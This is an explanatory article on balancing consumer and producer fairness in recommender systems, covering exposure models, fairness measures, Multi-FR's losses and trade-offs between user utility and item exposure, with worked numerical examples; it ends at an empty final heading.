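# Balancing consumer and producer fairness in recommender systems with multi-objective gradient methods

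## What do consumers and producers each want from a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects a short list of items for each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use them for products, streaming services for songs and films, and job sites for vacancies. Consumers are the people who receive the lists, and producers are the people or firms behind the items. Each list affects how good a consumer's suggestions are and which producers get a chance to earn attention and money. According to the survey *Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2020), academic research has largely concentrated on the user, while commercial systems have regularly considered other parties as well.

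Researchers who study fairness in recommendation ask whether a system serves different consumers equally well and gives producers a reasonable share of attention. These aims can conflict with each other and with accuracy. Multi-objective gradient methods pursue several aims at once during training by calculating a separate change to the model for each aim, then combining these changes into one update.

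### From past interactions to a ranked list

A recommender starts from a record of which consumers clicked, played, bought or rated which items. The record is a table with a row for each consumer and a column for each item. Nearly all of its cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate them. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used data from the gaming platform Steam, in which interactions between 8,183 consumers and 1,196 games fill less than 1% of the cells.

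Many recommender systems use embeddings to estimate how much a consumer will want an item. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few dozen, that the model learns for each consumer and each item. To get a relevance score, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the consumer's and the item's embeddings and adds up the results. For example, if a consumer's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), film A's is (0.8, 0.3) and film B's is (0.2, 0.9), then film A scores 0.75 and film B scores 0.27. The system sorts the items that are new to the consumer by score and shows the first K of them, often 10 or 20, as the top-K list.

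The numbers in the embeddings come from training. An objective is a quantity that engineers want to optimise, and in training they write it as a loss, a number to make as small as possible. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, the paper that introduced the Multi-FR system, use a common loss for accuracy. It compares an item that the consumer has interacted with (score s⁺) and one that the consumer has not (score s⁻):

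loss = −ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(s⁺ − s⁻) is the model's probability that the consumer prefers the first item. If the consumer in the example had watched film A and not film B, the loss would be 0.48. If they had watched B and not A, the model's ranking would be wrong and the loss would be 0.96.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the embeddings, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many pairs of items. The accuracy loss does not depend on who produced an item or which group a consumer belongs to.

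### Why ranking by relevance concentrates exposure

Exposure is the expected attention that an item or producer receives, given the positions at which the system shows it. Li and colleagues weight position r by 1/log₂(r + 1), a standard formula. First place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and twentieth place 0.23. If the list has 20 places, the item ranked twenty-first gets no exposure. Two items with almost the same relevance score can therefore receive very different exposure, and if many consumers have similar tastes, the same item gets less each time.

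*A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop through which popularity widens the gap. Some items start with more interactions because they are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised. A model trained on those interactions learns to recommend popular items because those recommendations usually succeed. Consumers then choose from the top of the list, and their choices become training data for the next version of the model. The survey also recounts a large field test at a North American retailer, where the recommender raised sales of niche items but raised sales of popular items more, and overall sales became less diverse. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers an audit of Twitter that found a similar pattern. Researchers set up fake accounts and compared personalised feeds with reverse-chronological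 ones. The personalised feeds gave extra visibility to a minority of accounts.

Li and colleagues measured inequality in exposure among producers with the Gini index, which is 0 when all producers receive the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single producer receives nearly all of it. LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the graph of links between consumers and items, had a Gini index of 0.87 for game publishers on Steam, 0.92 for video-game brands on Amazon and 0.97 for breweries on the review site BeerAdvocate. These figures use each producer's average exposure per item, so large catalogues alone cannot explain them. The researchers merged all producers with fewer than ten items into one, so the figures exclude inequality among those producers.

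Concentration depends heavily on the model and the catalogue, and recommendations can be less concentrated than this without being less accurate. SASRec, which models the order of each consumer's past choices, had lower Gini values on the same data (0.83, 0.45 and 0.76) and was also the more accurate of the two on all three datasets.

Concentration is not unfair in itself. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that bestsellers may be better than their rivals or appeal to more people, and that popular items are a sensible first suggestion for a newcomer whose tastes the system does not yet know. Calling an allocation (which items go to which consumers, and in what positions) unfair requires a standard for what producers ought to receive.

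### Why some consumers get worse lists

Training adds up the loss over all recorded interactions, and engineers usually judge the system by its average quality. Large groups of active consumers with conventional tastes dominate both the total loss and the average.

In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) tested this with music, film and anime data. For each domain, he split 3,000 consumers into three equal groups by their liking for popular items and ran two standard algorithms. The group with the least interest in popular items had the largest prediction errors in every case. The gap was modest. On a five-point scale for films, one algorithm's predictions were off by an average of 0.80 points for this group and 0.72 for the fans of popular films. The recommendation lists differed more. Films recommended to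 the niche group were on average 64% more popular than the films its members had rated, compared with 20% for the fans of popular films. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) had already found, using film data, that many algorithms fill niche viewers' lists with popular titles.

Recommendation accuracy also differs between demographic groups. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) studied about 359,000 listeners of the music service Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men and grew steadily worse with age. On Last.fm they were also worse for people from countries with few users. When the researchers trained a second model to predict how good each person's recommendations would be,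 the amount of past activity was the strongest predictor, followed by how popular the person's favourites were. Older listeners and women had less recorded activity, which may explain part of the gap. Poor recommendations could also have caused the lower activity by leading people to use the service less.

### What each party wants

*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) divides the parties to a recommender system into consumers, providers (here called producers) and the platform that runs it. On a job site, job seekers want vacancies that suit their skills and pay well, and employers want strong candidates to see their openings. The site wants revenue, which depends on keeping both sides, because job seekers who get useless suggestions and employers who get no acceptable applicants can go to a competitor. In fields such as employment and housing, the platform must also obey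 anti-discrimination law.

Who counts as a consumer or a producer depends on who receives the recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes a job portal that recommends candidates to recruiters. The recruiters are the consumers, and the job seekers, whose CVs are the items, are the producers.

The same paper uses a music service as an example. Listeners want enjoyment and discovery, artists and labels want income and recognition, and the service wants revenue and loyal customers. Exposure is only a rough measure of what an artist wants, because showing a song to people who skip it, or only to existing fans, would not enlarge the artist's audience. Burke and colleagues therefore sketch a more direct measure, which divides the number of new listeners who play a recommended song to the end by the size of the artist's existing audience.

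The platform's interest can also differ from the consumer's. Burke and colleagues quote a Spotify help page acknowledging that "commercial considerations, such as the cost of content" may influence its recommendations. They also show a simulation in which a shop looks for the most profitable items among those that each consumer is likely to rate highly. Lowering the minimum predicted rating from 4.9 to 3.0 out of 5 gives the shop many more profitable items to choose from, but consumers reject more of them. Profit peaks at a minimum of 4.5, so a platform that cares only about profit still has a reason to keep its lists relevant, though not to make them as relevant as possible.

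Harming one side can also harm the other. Wu and colleagues imagine a film platform that caters to adults because they bring in most of the money. Children see few cartoons, cartoon makers earn too little and leave, and adults who later want a cartoon have a poorer selection.

### Fairness to more than one side

Earlier work on fairness in machine learning mostly concerned decisions about a single set of people, such as applicants for a loan. In the 2017 paper, a workshop poster, Burke argued that recommendation may require fairness to several parties, and distinguished three cases:

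- C-fairness concerns consumers only. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, all the products come from one firm, so the only question is how the bank treats different customers.
- P-fairness concerns producers only. Burke's example is Kiva, a site where members fund small loans to entrepreneurs without interest. The members are in effect donors, and the concern is how capital reaches the different lending partners.
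- CP-fairness concerns both. A job site may need to show men and women with similar qualifications jobs of similar rank and salary, and also to recommend jobs at minority-owned firms to the best candidates as often as jobs at white-owned firms.

Burke noted that producers are in a harder position than consumers because they cannot ask for a recommendation. They must wait for a suitable consumer to arrive, which may happen rarely. Burke suggested making the ranking fair to consumers first and then letting producers bid for places in it with an artificial currency, but did not settle how this combination would affect each party.

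In *Balanced Neighborhoods for Multi-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger (2018) adapted a recommender that relies on "neighbourhoods" of similar consumers or items. They made these neighbourhoods more balanced and obtained fairer outcomes with little loss of ranking quality. However, they treated consumers and producers as separate cases, which left open how to serve both at once.

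Fairness to consumers or producers can apply to groups or to individuals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, explain the difference with a hiring system. Group fairness requires similar treatment of groups defined by an attribute such as gender, so one compares the hiring rates or salaries of men and women. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people, so two candidates with nearly the same profile should get nearly the same salary. Neither kind guarantees the other. Suppose four equally good musicians are split into two groups of two. If the musicians in one group get 50 views each and those in the other get 100 and 0, both groups average 50 views, but one musician gets none. Researchers' formulas for each kind of fairness differ in what they count and what they compare it with.

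Measuring fairness to producers also requires knowing who they are. Most public datasets do not record this, so researchers often use items as a stand-in. Wu and colleagues do so, arguing that fairness to items ultimately benefits the people who supply them. However, inequality across items can overstate or understate inequality across producers. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), one recommender had a Gini index of 0.68 across pieces of content but 0.32 across their creators, while another had 0.20 across content and 0.26 across creators.

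### Comparing systems on two objectives

When two systems are compared on two objectives, neither may be better overall, because each may score higher on a different objective. Suppose an engineer measures four candidate systems for quality to consumers, using NDCG (a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top), and for fairness to producers, on a scale where 1 is best. The numbers in this example are invented.

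| System | Quality for consumers | Fairness to producers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 |

System B is better than C on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose C. One solution dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal when no other solution dominates it, which means that no objective can improve without another getting worse. Of these four candidates, A, B and D are Pareto optimal, and their outcomes form the Pareto frontier.

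Pareto optimality only rules out systems that could improve on one objective without getting worse on another. It gives no reason to prefer B to D, and it does not make a system fair, since A is Pareto optimal despite treating producers worst. It also depends on which alternatives are available. A real recommender has too many possible settings to try them all, so a system that looks optimal among four candidates may fall well short of what the model could achieve. Experiments are needed to find out how steep the trade-off is in practice and whether there is always one.

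Engineers can look for better trade-offs by re-ranking, which changes the lists the system builds from the relevance scores but not the scores themselves. They can instead use joint learning, which trains the relevance scores and the resulting allocation of exposure together, so that each objective's gradient helps shape the embeddings.

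## How is fairness to each side measured?

Engineers usually measure fairness to consumers by the quality of their recommendation lists and fairness to producers by the exposure they receive. Estimating exposure requires a model of how people read a list.

### Exposure at each position

The logarithmic weights that Li and colleagues used are one such model. Multi-FR uses another, in which a consumer who has looked at one item goes on to the next with a fixed probability γ, the patience factor. For an item at rank r,

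exposure = γ^(r − 1)

With a patience of 0.5, the first three places have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) uses a patience of 0.8 in its experiments, which gives tenth place a weight of 0.13 and twentieth place 0.01. The logarithmic formula gives those places 0.29 and 0.23, so whether a place far down the list is worth anything to a producer depends largely on the choice of model.

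Suppose a shop shows the same two items to 100 consumers, with relevance scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for every consumer and a patience of 0.5. If the shop always puts the first item on top, that item gets 100 × 1 = 100 units of exposure and the other gets 100 × 0.5 = 50. The first item is only 4% more relevant but gets 100% more exposure. If the shop alternates the order, each item gets 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 75. Consumers lose very little, because the total relevance weighted by exposure falls only from 75.5 to 75.

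A single list can never treat the two items equally, because one of them has to come first. Researchers therefore often use a stochastic ranking policy, a rule that draws each ranking at random from a learned distribution, and measure the exposure that an item can expect from it:

E(u, i) = Σ over all rankings of (probability of the ranking for consumer u) × γ^(rank of item i − 1)

A common policy, the Plackett–Luce model, fills the list from the top and picks each item with a probability proportional to e^(relevance score). In the example, it would put the first item on top 50.5% of the time, which gives the two items expected exposures of 75.25 and 74.75. Dividing all scores by a number above 1 makes the rankings more random, and dividing by a number below 1 brings them closer to the fixed order.

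This kind of fairness builds up over many lists, so the measurement depends on the period it covers. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (2026), which models platforms as random processes, separates fairness at one moment from fairness over the long run. Even if a platform is fair over the long run, a small seller may not be able to wait long for its turn at the top.

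### Fairness to consumers

Most measures of fairness to consumers start from NDCG. For a list that stops after k items,

DCG@k = Σ from r = 1 to k of (relevance of the item at rank r) / log₂(r + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

In Multi-FR, Wu and colleagues average NDCG over the members of each group at every list length from 1 to K, then compare the groups:

consumer loss = average over all pairs of groups (G, H) of Σ from k = 1 to K of (NDCG@k for G − NDCG@k for H)²

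The comparison covers gender, with two groups, and age, with seven bands and therefore 21 pairs. Sorting has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of these scores.

Comparing the groups at every list length catches differences that the full list can hide. Suppose men average 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 at lengths one, two and three, while women average 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36. There is no gap at length three, but the loss is 0.10² + 0.04² + 0² = 0.0116 because men found what they wanted higher up in the list.

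A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse lists. If two groups score 0.40 and 0.30 under one system and 0.28 and 0.28 under another, the second system has no gap, yet both groups are worse off. Minimum utility avoids this problem by counting only the worst-off:

minimum utility = lowest NDCG of any consumer, or of any group

By this standard, the first system is better, at 0.30 against 0.28. However, the minimum over individual consumers often fails to distinguish between systems. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested seven recommenders on the MovieLens film data. Even the most accurate one put a relevant item in the top ten for only 35% of consumers. The rest had an NDCG of zero, so the minimum was zero for all seven systems. Researchers can instead take the minimum over groups, or average over a worst-off share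 of consumers (a measure called CVaR).

Another standard comes from fair division, the theory of how to split goods among people. As Wu and colleagues report, Patro and colleagues applied envy-freeness up to one item to recommendation. Let V_u(L) be the total relevance to consumer u of the items in list L. The standard holds if, for every pair of consumers u and v, there is some item i in v's list such that

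V_u(u's list) ≥ V_u(v's list without i)

For example, Ana values her own three items at a total of 1.9 and Ben's at 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. She prefers Ben's list, but without the item she values most, it would be worth only 1.5 to her, less than her own list, so the standard holds for Ana.

If every consumer received the K items with the highest relevance scores for them, nobody would envy anyone, because no other list of that length could score higher for them. Envy arises when the system moves items between lists to share exposure among producers. The standard therefore limits how unevenly consumers lose relevance for the sake of fairness to producers. It doesn't help a person with unusual tastes who finds every list poor, because they wouldn't prefer anyone else's list to their own.

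Group averages can also hide large differences between individuals. In one of Rampisela's comparisons, a group of 11 consumers averaged an NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 averaged 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the two groups but 0.446 across the 912 individuals. In tests of eight recommenders on three datasets, no group measure consistently ranked them in the same order as any individual measure.

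Most measures for individuals compare all consumers, although individual fairness usually means similar treatment of similar people. Rampisela found only one existing measure that took similarity into account, and it compared the items in people's lists, not how well the lists suited them. The thesis proposes a replacement:

pairwise unfairness = average over all pairs of consumers (u, v) of similarity(u, v) × |NDCG of u − NDCG of v|

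A large gap in recommendation quality between two people raises this score a lot if their histories are similar, but only a little if they are very different.

### Fairness to producers

Producer measures differ mainly in how much exposure they treat as fair. Equal exposure requires every item, or every group's average item, to receive the same amount. Exposure in proportion to merit requires

exposure of i / merit of i = exposure of j / merit of j

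where merit usually means relevance. In the two-item example, equal exposure gives 75 units to each item and proportional exposure gives 76.5 and 73.5. Position weights can make proportionality impossible. If the relevance scores were 0.9 and 0.1, the proportional shares would be 135 and 15, but an item that is always on top gets only 100, and one that is always second still gets 50.

Diaz and colleagues, whose framework the 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues extends, proposed that items of comparable relevance should receive equal exposure in expectation. Multi-FR turns this idea into a target exposure. It divides items into those that the consumer has interacted with, which count as relevant, and all others. For a consumer with t relevant items out of n, the target is

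(1/t) × Σ from r = 1 to t of γ^(r − 1), for each relevant item

(1/(n − t)) × Σ from r = t + 1 to n of γ^(r − 1), for each other item

The relevant items share the top t places equally and the others share the remaining places. Multi-FR then averages the actual and target exposures over the items in each group and over a batch of consumers, and takes the squared distance:

producer loss = Σ over groups of (average exposure of the group − average target of the group)²

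Wu and colleagues use two kinds of groups: five popularity bands, each with 20% of the items, and, for film data, 18 genres.

The result depends heavily on which items count as relevant. If all 100 consumers in the example have interacted with both items, the target is 75 units each. If they have interacted only with the first, the targets are 100 and 50, so the fixed order is perfectly fair. An item that few people have seen will have few interactions and therefore a low target. In the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues warn about this inherited bias and suggest that, for groups, the exposure from a random ranking may sometimes be a better target.

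| Standard | Exposure it requires for the two items |
|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 75 and 75 |
| In proportion to relevance | 76.5 and 73.5 |
| Multi-FR target, both items relevant | 75 and 75 |
| Multi-FR target, only the first relevant | 100 and 50 |

Multi-FR's published formulas are also inconsistent. The target uses γ^r where the formula above has γ^(r − 1), but the smooth ranks used in training start at zero, so the top item gets an exposure of γ⁰ = 1. The targets therefore add up to less than the available exposure, and the loss cannot reach zero. If the code follows the published formulas and patience (γ) is 0.8, the loss for groups of equal size is lowest when exposure is 80% of the way from equal shares to the intended target, which is slightly more egalitarian than the stated standard.

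Minimum exposure guarantees each item a certain number of appearances and leaves the rest of the allocation open. With m consumers, lists of K items and a catalogue of n items, an equal split allows

guaranteed appearances = K × m / n, rounded down

With 1,000 consumers, 3,000 items and a list of ten items for each consumer, the guarantee is three appearances per item. A related score is the share of items that meet this guarantee.

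The Gini index summarises inequality across all items or producers. With their exposures e₁ to eₙ in order from smallest to largest,

Gini = Σ from j = 1 to n of (2j − n − 1) × eⱼ / (n × Σ from j = 1 to n of eⱼ)

This is (−50 + 100) / (2 × 150) = 0.17 for the fixed order in the example and 0 for the alternating order.

Producers mostly care about exposure because it leads to sales. Wu and colleagues justify their use of exposure by saying that it is closely related to profit, but they do not measure profit. A direct measure would be

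expected sales value = Σ over consumers and the producer's items of exposure × probability of purchase once seen × price

Suppose two items each get 75 units of exposure. If 4% of viewers buy the first at £10 and 1% buy the second at £30, the first earns £30 and the second £22.50. Equal exposure therefore gives unequal income. Equalising income would mean showing the second item more often to people who mostly do not want it. When prices are unknown, researchers can estimate an item's "impact" by multiplying its exposure by its relevance. Rampisela examines two such measures, which count the items whose impact is at least 10% higher or lower than it would be if all items had the same exposure.

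### Measuring both sides together

The measures above look at consumers or producers separately, so they can miss a pattern in who sees what. In the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues, the same five researchers who built Multi-FR, defined six measures that look at both sides at once. All six start from the difference between E(u, i), the exposure of item i to consumer u, and T(u, i), its target. They differ in how much they average before squaring:

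deviation(U, D) = average over consumers u in U and items i in D of E(u, i) − T(u, i)

unfairness = average over all the sets U and D of deviation(U, D)²

The sets can be as small as one consumer and one item or as large as everyone. A score of zero is best.

| | Single items | Groups of items |
|---|---|---|
| Each consumer separately | II-F | IG-F |
| Each group of consumers | GI-F | GG-F |
| All consumers together | AI-F | AG-F |

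(I stands for individual, G for group, A for all and F for fairness. The consumer side comes first.)

The paper illustrates the differences with a job site that has two men, two women, two high-paying jobs (H1 and H2) and two low-paying jobs (L1 and L2). All four jobs suit all four people. The site shows one job at a time, so an ideal system would show each person each job 25% of the time. The table below gives six systems that fit the paper's description. Each system shows a person only two jobs, splitting the time equally between them.

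| System | Man 1 | Man 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Measures above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H1, L1 | H2, L2 | H1, L1 | H2, L2 | II-F |
| B | H1, H2 | L1, L2 | H1, H2 | L1, L2 | II-F, IG-F |
| C | H1, L1 | H1, L1 | H2, L2 | H2, L2 | II-F, GI-F |
| D | H1, L1 | H1, L1 | H1, L1 | H1, L1 | II-F, GI-F, AI-F |
| E | H1, H2 | H1, H2 | L1, L2 | L1, L2 | II-F, IG-F, GI-F, GG-F |
| F | H1, H2 | H1, H2 | H1, H2 | H1, H2 | all six |

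Every exposure differs from its target by 0.25, so II-F is 0.25² = 0.0625 for all six systems. The other measures separate them. System B shows some people only well-paid jobs and others only badly paid ones, regardless of gender. System E shows the well-paid jobs only to men. System F never shows the badly paid jobs to anyone, which is bad for the employers offering them.

Multi-FR also fails to detect the unfairness in System E. With equal weights for consumers and items, AG-F equals Multi-FR's producer loss divided by the number of groups. Both are zero here because each kind of job gets its full share of exposure overall. Multi-FR's consumer loss is also zero, because every job shown is relevant and everyone's NDCG is therefore 1. A job site could steer women into low-paying work while both of Multi-FR's losses stay at zero.

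A system with a perfect II-F score would also score perfectly on the other five measures, but real systems do not achieve perfect II-F scores. Wu and colleagues tested 15 recommenders on MovieLens data, each at seven levels of randomness. The ranking of these 105 systems by II-F typically had little in common with their rankings by the other five measures. GG-F and AG-F produced very similar rankings, probably because the researchers had divided consumers into only a few groups.

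II-F behaves differently partly because it also rewards accuracy. The squared difference expands to

(E − T)² = E² − 2ET + T²

The first term is smallest when the system spreads exposure evenly. The second lowers the total when exposure goes to relevant items. The third does not depend on the system. More randomness improves the first term but worsens the second. The researchers compared how well five recommenders balanced the two terms across all levels of randomness. SLIM, which learns how strongly each item predicts the others, came first for II-F. WRMF, a method based on embeddings, came first for GI-F, GG-F, AI-F and AG-F.

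### What gaps between intersecting groups can hide

*Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a film site with 100 men and 100 women. Ninety of the men like horror and ten like romance, while 90 of the women like romance and ten like horror. The site recommends one horror film to every man and one romance to every woman. Men and women are equally satisfied, at 90%, and each genre gets 100 recommendations, but none of the ten women who like horror or the ten men who like romance gets a suitable film.

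To detect this, Wang and colleagues pair each group of consumers with each group of items. For a given pair, they take the consumers who would like at least one unseen item from the item group and calculate

utility of the pair = average over these consumers of (liked items from the group in the top K) / (all liked, unseen items from the group)

A system is fair if the utilities of any two pairs differ by no more than a small number ε. In the example, the utility is 1 for the men-horror and women-romance pairs, and 0 for the men-romance and women-horror pairs.

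GG-F also pairs groups with groups, but it would barely reflect the problem, because the ten people who lose out make up a small part of their group's average. Wang and colleagues' measure gives them a separate score. With one film per genre, the target for men would be 90% horror and 10% romance, but the system gives them 100% and 0%. Each deviation is 0.1, so GG-F is 0.01. It would be 0.81 if the site showed everyone the wrong genre for their gender.

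The same pattern appears in real data, though less starkly. Wang and colleagues trained a standard recommender on MovieLens ratings of children's and horror films. Its top 20 recommendations contained on average 50.7% of the films that women went on to watch and 50.2% of those that men watched, so the system looked fair by gender, but the figures for the four pairs of gender and genre were much further apart.

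| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Children's films | 52.2% | 46.7% |
| Horror films | 41.3% | 48.1% |

The best figure is about 26% higher than the worst. FairNeg, a training method for fairness between groups of items, nearly equalized the overall figures for the two genres, at 42.8% and 42.7%. But across men and women in each genre, the best figure was still 18% higher than the worst, and men's figure for children's films, already the second lowest, fell to 44.9%. Multi-FR narrowed the gap between men and women but made recommendations of horror films to women slightly worse. Its producer loss is designed for fair exposure, not for this kind of accuracy.

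Pairing seven age bands with 18 genres would give finer groups, but some of the 126 pairs would contain so few people that their scores would depend heavily on chance.

### Where the measures go wrong

A Gini index of 0.8 sounds like severe inequality, but it can be the best score available. Suppose a site has 100 consumers, lists of ten and 5,000 items. Even if all 1,000 places go to different items, 4,000 items get nothing and the Gini index is 0.8. The other end of the scale can be out of reach too. As Rampisela shows, the worst realistic case is a system that recommends the same K items to everyone, which has a Gini index of 1 − K/n if every place on the list counts equally. For an insurer with 20 products and lists of ten, that is only 0.5. The thesis corrects the index by rescaling it between the two achievable limits:

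corrected Gini = (Gini − lowest achievable) / (highest achievable − lowest achievable)

The correction makes little difference for MovieLens, which has more than 3,000 films, but it can change the conclusion for a small catalogue. It is harder to make when exposure depends on position, because there is no general formula for the fairest allocation. The minimum-exposure score is useless when there are fewer recommendation slots than items. The guaranteed minimum then rounds down to zero appearances, so every item meets it and the score is always perfect.

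Different measures can also make the same lists look fair or unfair. For music recommendations on Last.fm, Rampisela found that a neural recommender called MultiVAE showed 68% of the catalogue to at least one person, which seems reasonably fair. But its Gini index was 0.78, which seems unfair, and its score on Jain's index, a measure from computer networking that equals 1 when all items appear equally often, was 0.13, which looks even worse. The measures mostly ranked the seven recommenders similarly but differed on how fair each one was.

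Other conflicts between measures do change how systems rank. One measure compares how often items appear but ignores items that never appear. By this measure, a system that recommends the most popular artists to everyone was fairer on Last.fm than SLIM, although it used 1% of the catalogue and SLIM used 15%. Among the joint measures, Rampisela found that II-F tends to agree with measures of accuracy and AI-F with measures of equal exposure. The choice between them therefore partly determines whether an accurate system or an egalitarian one ranks higher.

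Recommendations can score well on measures that ignore relevance, such as the Gini index, even when they suit consumers poorly. If one item suits all 100 consumers and another suits none, putting each first for half of the consumers gives a perfect Gini index of 0, but 50 of them see an unsuitable item first. A low Gini index is therefore desirable only if the lists are also accurate.

Including relevance in the formula does not always improve a fairness measure. One measure in the thesis divides each relevant item's exposure by its relevance and compares the results between items. The corrected version of this measure gives the best score to a list with as few relevant items as possible. If no relevant items appear, they all have a ratio of zero, so the list gets a perfect fairness score.

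Relevance is also mostly unknown, because people rate or buy only a fraction of what they would like. Rampisela illustrates the problem with a measure that averages the difference between each item's relevance and its exposure weight, where 0 is best. In the example, a consumer gets a ranked list of five items. The first two are relevant, and the relevance of the other three is unknown. The measure gives the first item a weight of 1 and the rest 0. If the three unknown items are irrelevant, the score is 0.2, and if they are relevant, it is 0.8. Most datasets treat unknown items as irrelevant, so a list can look much fairer than it is.

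Given these problems, Rampisela recommends using the original exposure measures only to compare systems, and the corrected versions to judge how close a single system comes to the fairest possible result. Rampisela also advises reporting fairness and relevance separately, since existing formulas that combine them can hide which one has changed.

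## What does fairness to producers cost consumers?

A place in a list can go to only one item, so giving neglected producers more exposure usually means showing some consumers items they want less. Consumers may lose anywhere from nothing to most of the value of their recommendations, depending on circumstances. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) presents a mathematical model that explains much of this range.

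### The price of fairness

In the model, the platform draws one item at random for each consumer, with probabilities that it can set separately for each person. Let w_ij be the value of showing item j to consumer i, such as the probability of a click, and let p_ij be the probability that the platform shows it. A good match benefits both sides equally. The model measures each side's utility as a share of the most it could get if the platform ignored everyone else:

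utility of consumer i = Σ over items j of p_ij × w_ij / (the largest w_ij for consumer i)

utility of item j = Σ over consumers i of p_ij × w_ij / Σ over consumers i of w_ij

Each score is divided by the best result that the consumer or item could get, so a consumer who always gets their favourite item scores 1, as does an item that the platform shows to everyone. An unpopular item therefore doesn't need as many clicks as a popular one to count as fairly treated.

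Fairness to each side is the utility of its worst-off member. The platform first works out the highest minimum, I*, that it could guarantee to every item. It then does the best it can for the worst-off consumer while guaranteeing items some fraction f of that amount:

maximise the lowest consumer utility, subject to: lowest item utility ≥ f × I*

With f = 0 there is no floor, so every consumer gets their favourite and scores 1. The price of fairness is the share of the worst-off consumer's utility lost when f rises from 0 to 1.

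Greenwood and colleagues illustrate this with two films. Suppose half of 100 consumers value film A at 0.9 and film B at 0.1, and the other half value them the other way round. If everyone gets their favourite, each film has a utility of 50 × 0.9 / (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) = 0.9. No allocation could give the worse-off film more, so the price of fairness is zero.

Now suppose that all 100 consumers value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Each film's utility is then its share of the recommendations, so the strictest floor requires a 50–50 split. Every consumer scores (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.56, a loss of 44%. The loss is proportional to B's share, so a floor half as strict, which gives B a quarter of the recommendations, reduces it to 22%. The loss can be much larger with more items. If there were ten films and everyone cared about only one of them, the strictest floor would leave consumers with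 about a tenth of their best possible utility.

### Why similar tastes raise the price

Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of items and two types of consumer with exactly opposite tastes. The price of fairness is lowest when the population is split evenly between the types, and it rises steadily as the split becomes more uneven.

Fairness to producers leaves consumer utility unchanged only when enough consumers prefer each item. Suppose we add film C, which everyone values at 0.2, to the two films that divide the audience evenly. If C gets a share q of the recommendations, its utility is q, and A and B each have a utility of 0.9 × (1 − q). The lowest of the three utilities is highest when all three are equal, at q = 0.47. Consumers then get 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.63 of their maximum utility, a loss of 37%, even though the two groups have perfectly opposed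 tastes in A and B. If everyone shared the first group's tastes, each film would need a third of the recommendations and the loss would be 56%.

In the example, the strictest floor gives 47% of all recommendations to C, a film that nobody much likes. Halving the floor cuts C's share to 24% and consumers' loss to 18%.

The proof relies on the best allocation leaving most combinations of consumer type and item unused. With K types of consumer, some optimal allocation gives at most K − 1 items to more than one type. In the example, A and B each go only to their own fans, while C goes to both groups. This sparsity makes it possible to write the solution exactly and see how it changes with the mix of tastes.

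Greenwood and colleagues conclude that platforms should apply a floor to the whole population rather than separately within each submarket. If a film site applied a floor only among horror fans, it would have to recommend romances to people who mostly dislike them. If it applied the same floor across all its users, it could recommend the romances to people who want them.

### When the platform does not know what people want

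A platform has little information about a new consumer and may assume their tastes are average. Greenwood and colleagues show that a floor for items can then harm new consumers in particular.

In the three-film example, suppose that 20 of the 100 consumers are new. Each belongs to one of the two groups, but the platform doesn't know which, so it estimates that they value A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.2. Without a floor, it might pick A or B at random for them, which gives them 0.56 of their best possible utility on average. With the strictest floor, it has to show C to somebody. It estimates that showing C instead of a favourite lowers an existing consumer's utility by 0.7 but a new consumer's by only 0.3, so it always shows C to the new consumers. They get 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 of their best possible utility. If the platform had known everyone's tastes, nobody would have got less than 0.63.

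Greenwood and colleagues call the relative loss from wrong estimates the price of misestimation:

price of misestimation = (lowest consumer utility if tastes were known − lowest consumer utility under the estimates) / lowest consumer utility if tastes were known

In the example, the loss is 44% without a floor and 65% with one. The paper's second theorem covers populations like this one, with two opposed types and some new consumers. Without a floor, the platform can always keep the loss at or below 50%. With the strictest floor, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Maximising the utility of the worst-off consumer does not prevent this, because the platform underestimates how much the new consumers lose.

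People with flexible tastes are in a similar position, because the platform can give them unpopular items with less apparent harm to them. Farastu and colleagues argued that this gives consumers a reason to appear pickier than they are, as Greenwood and colleagues note.

### A test with research papers

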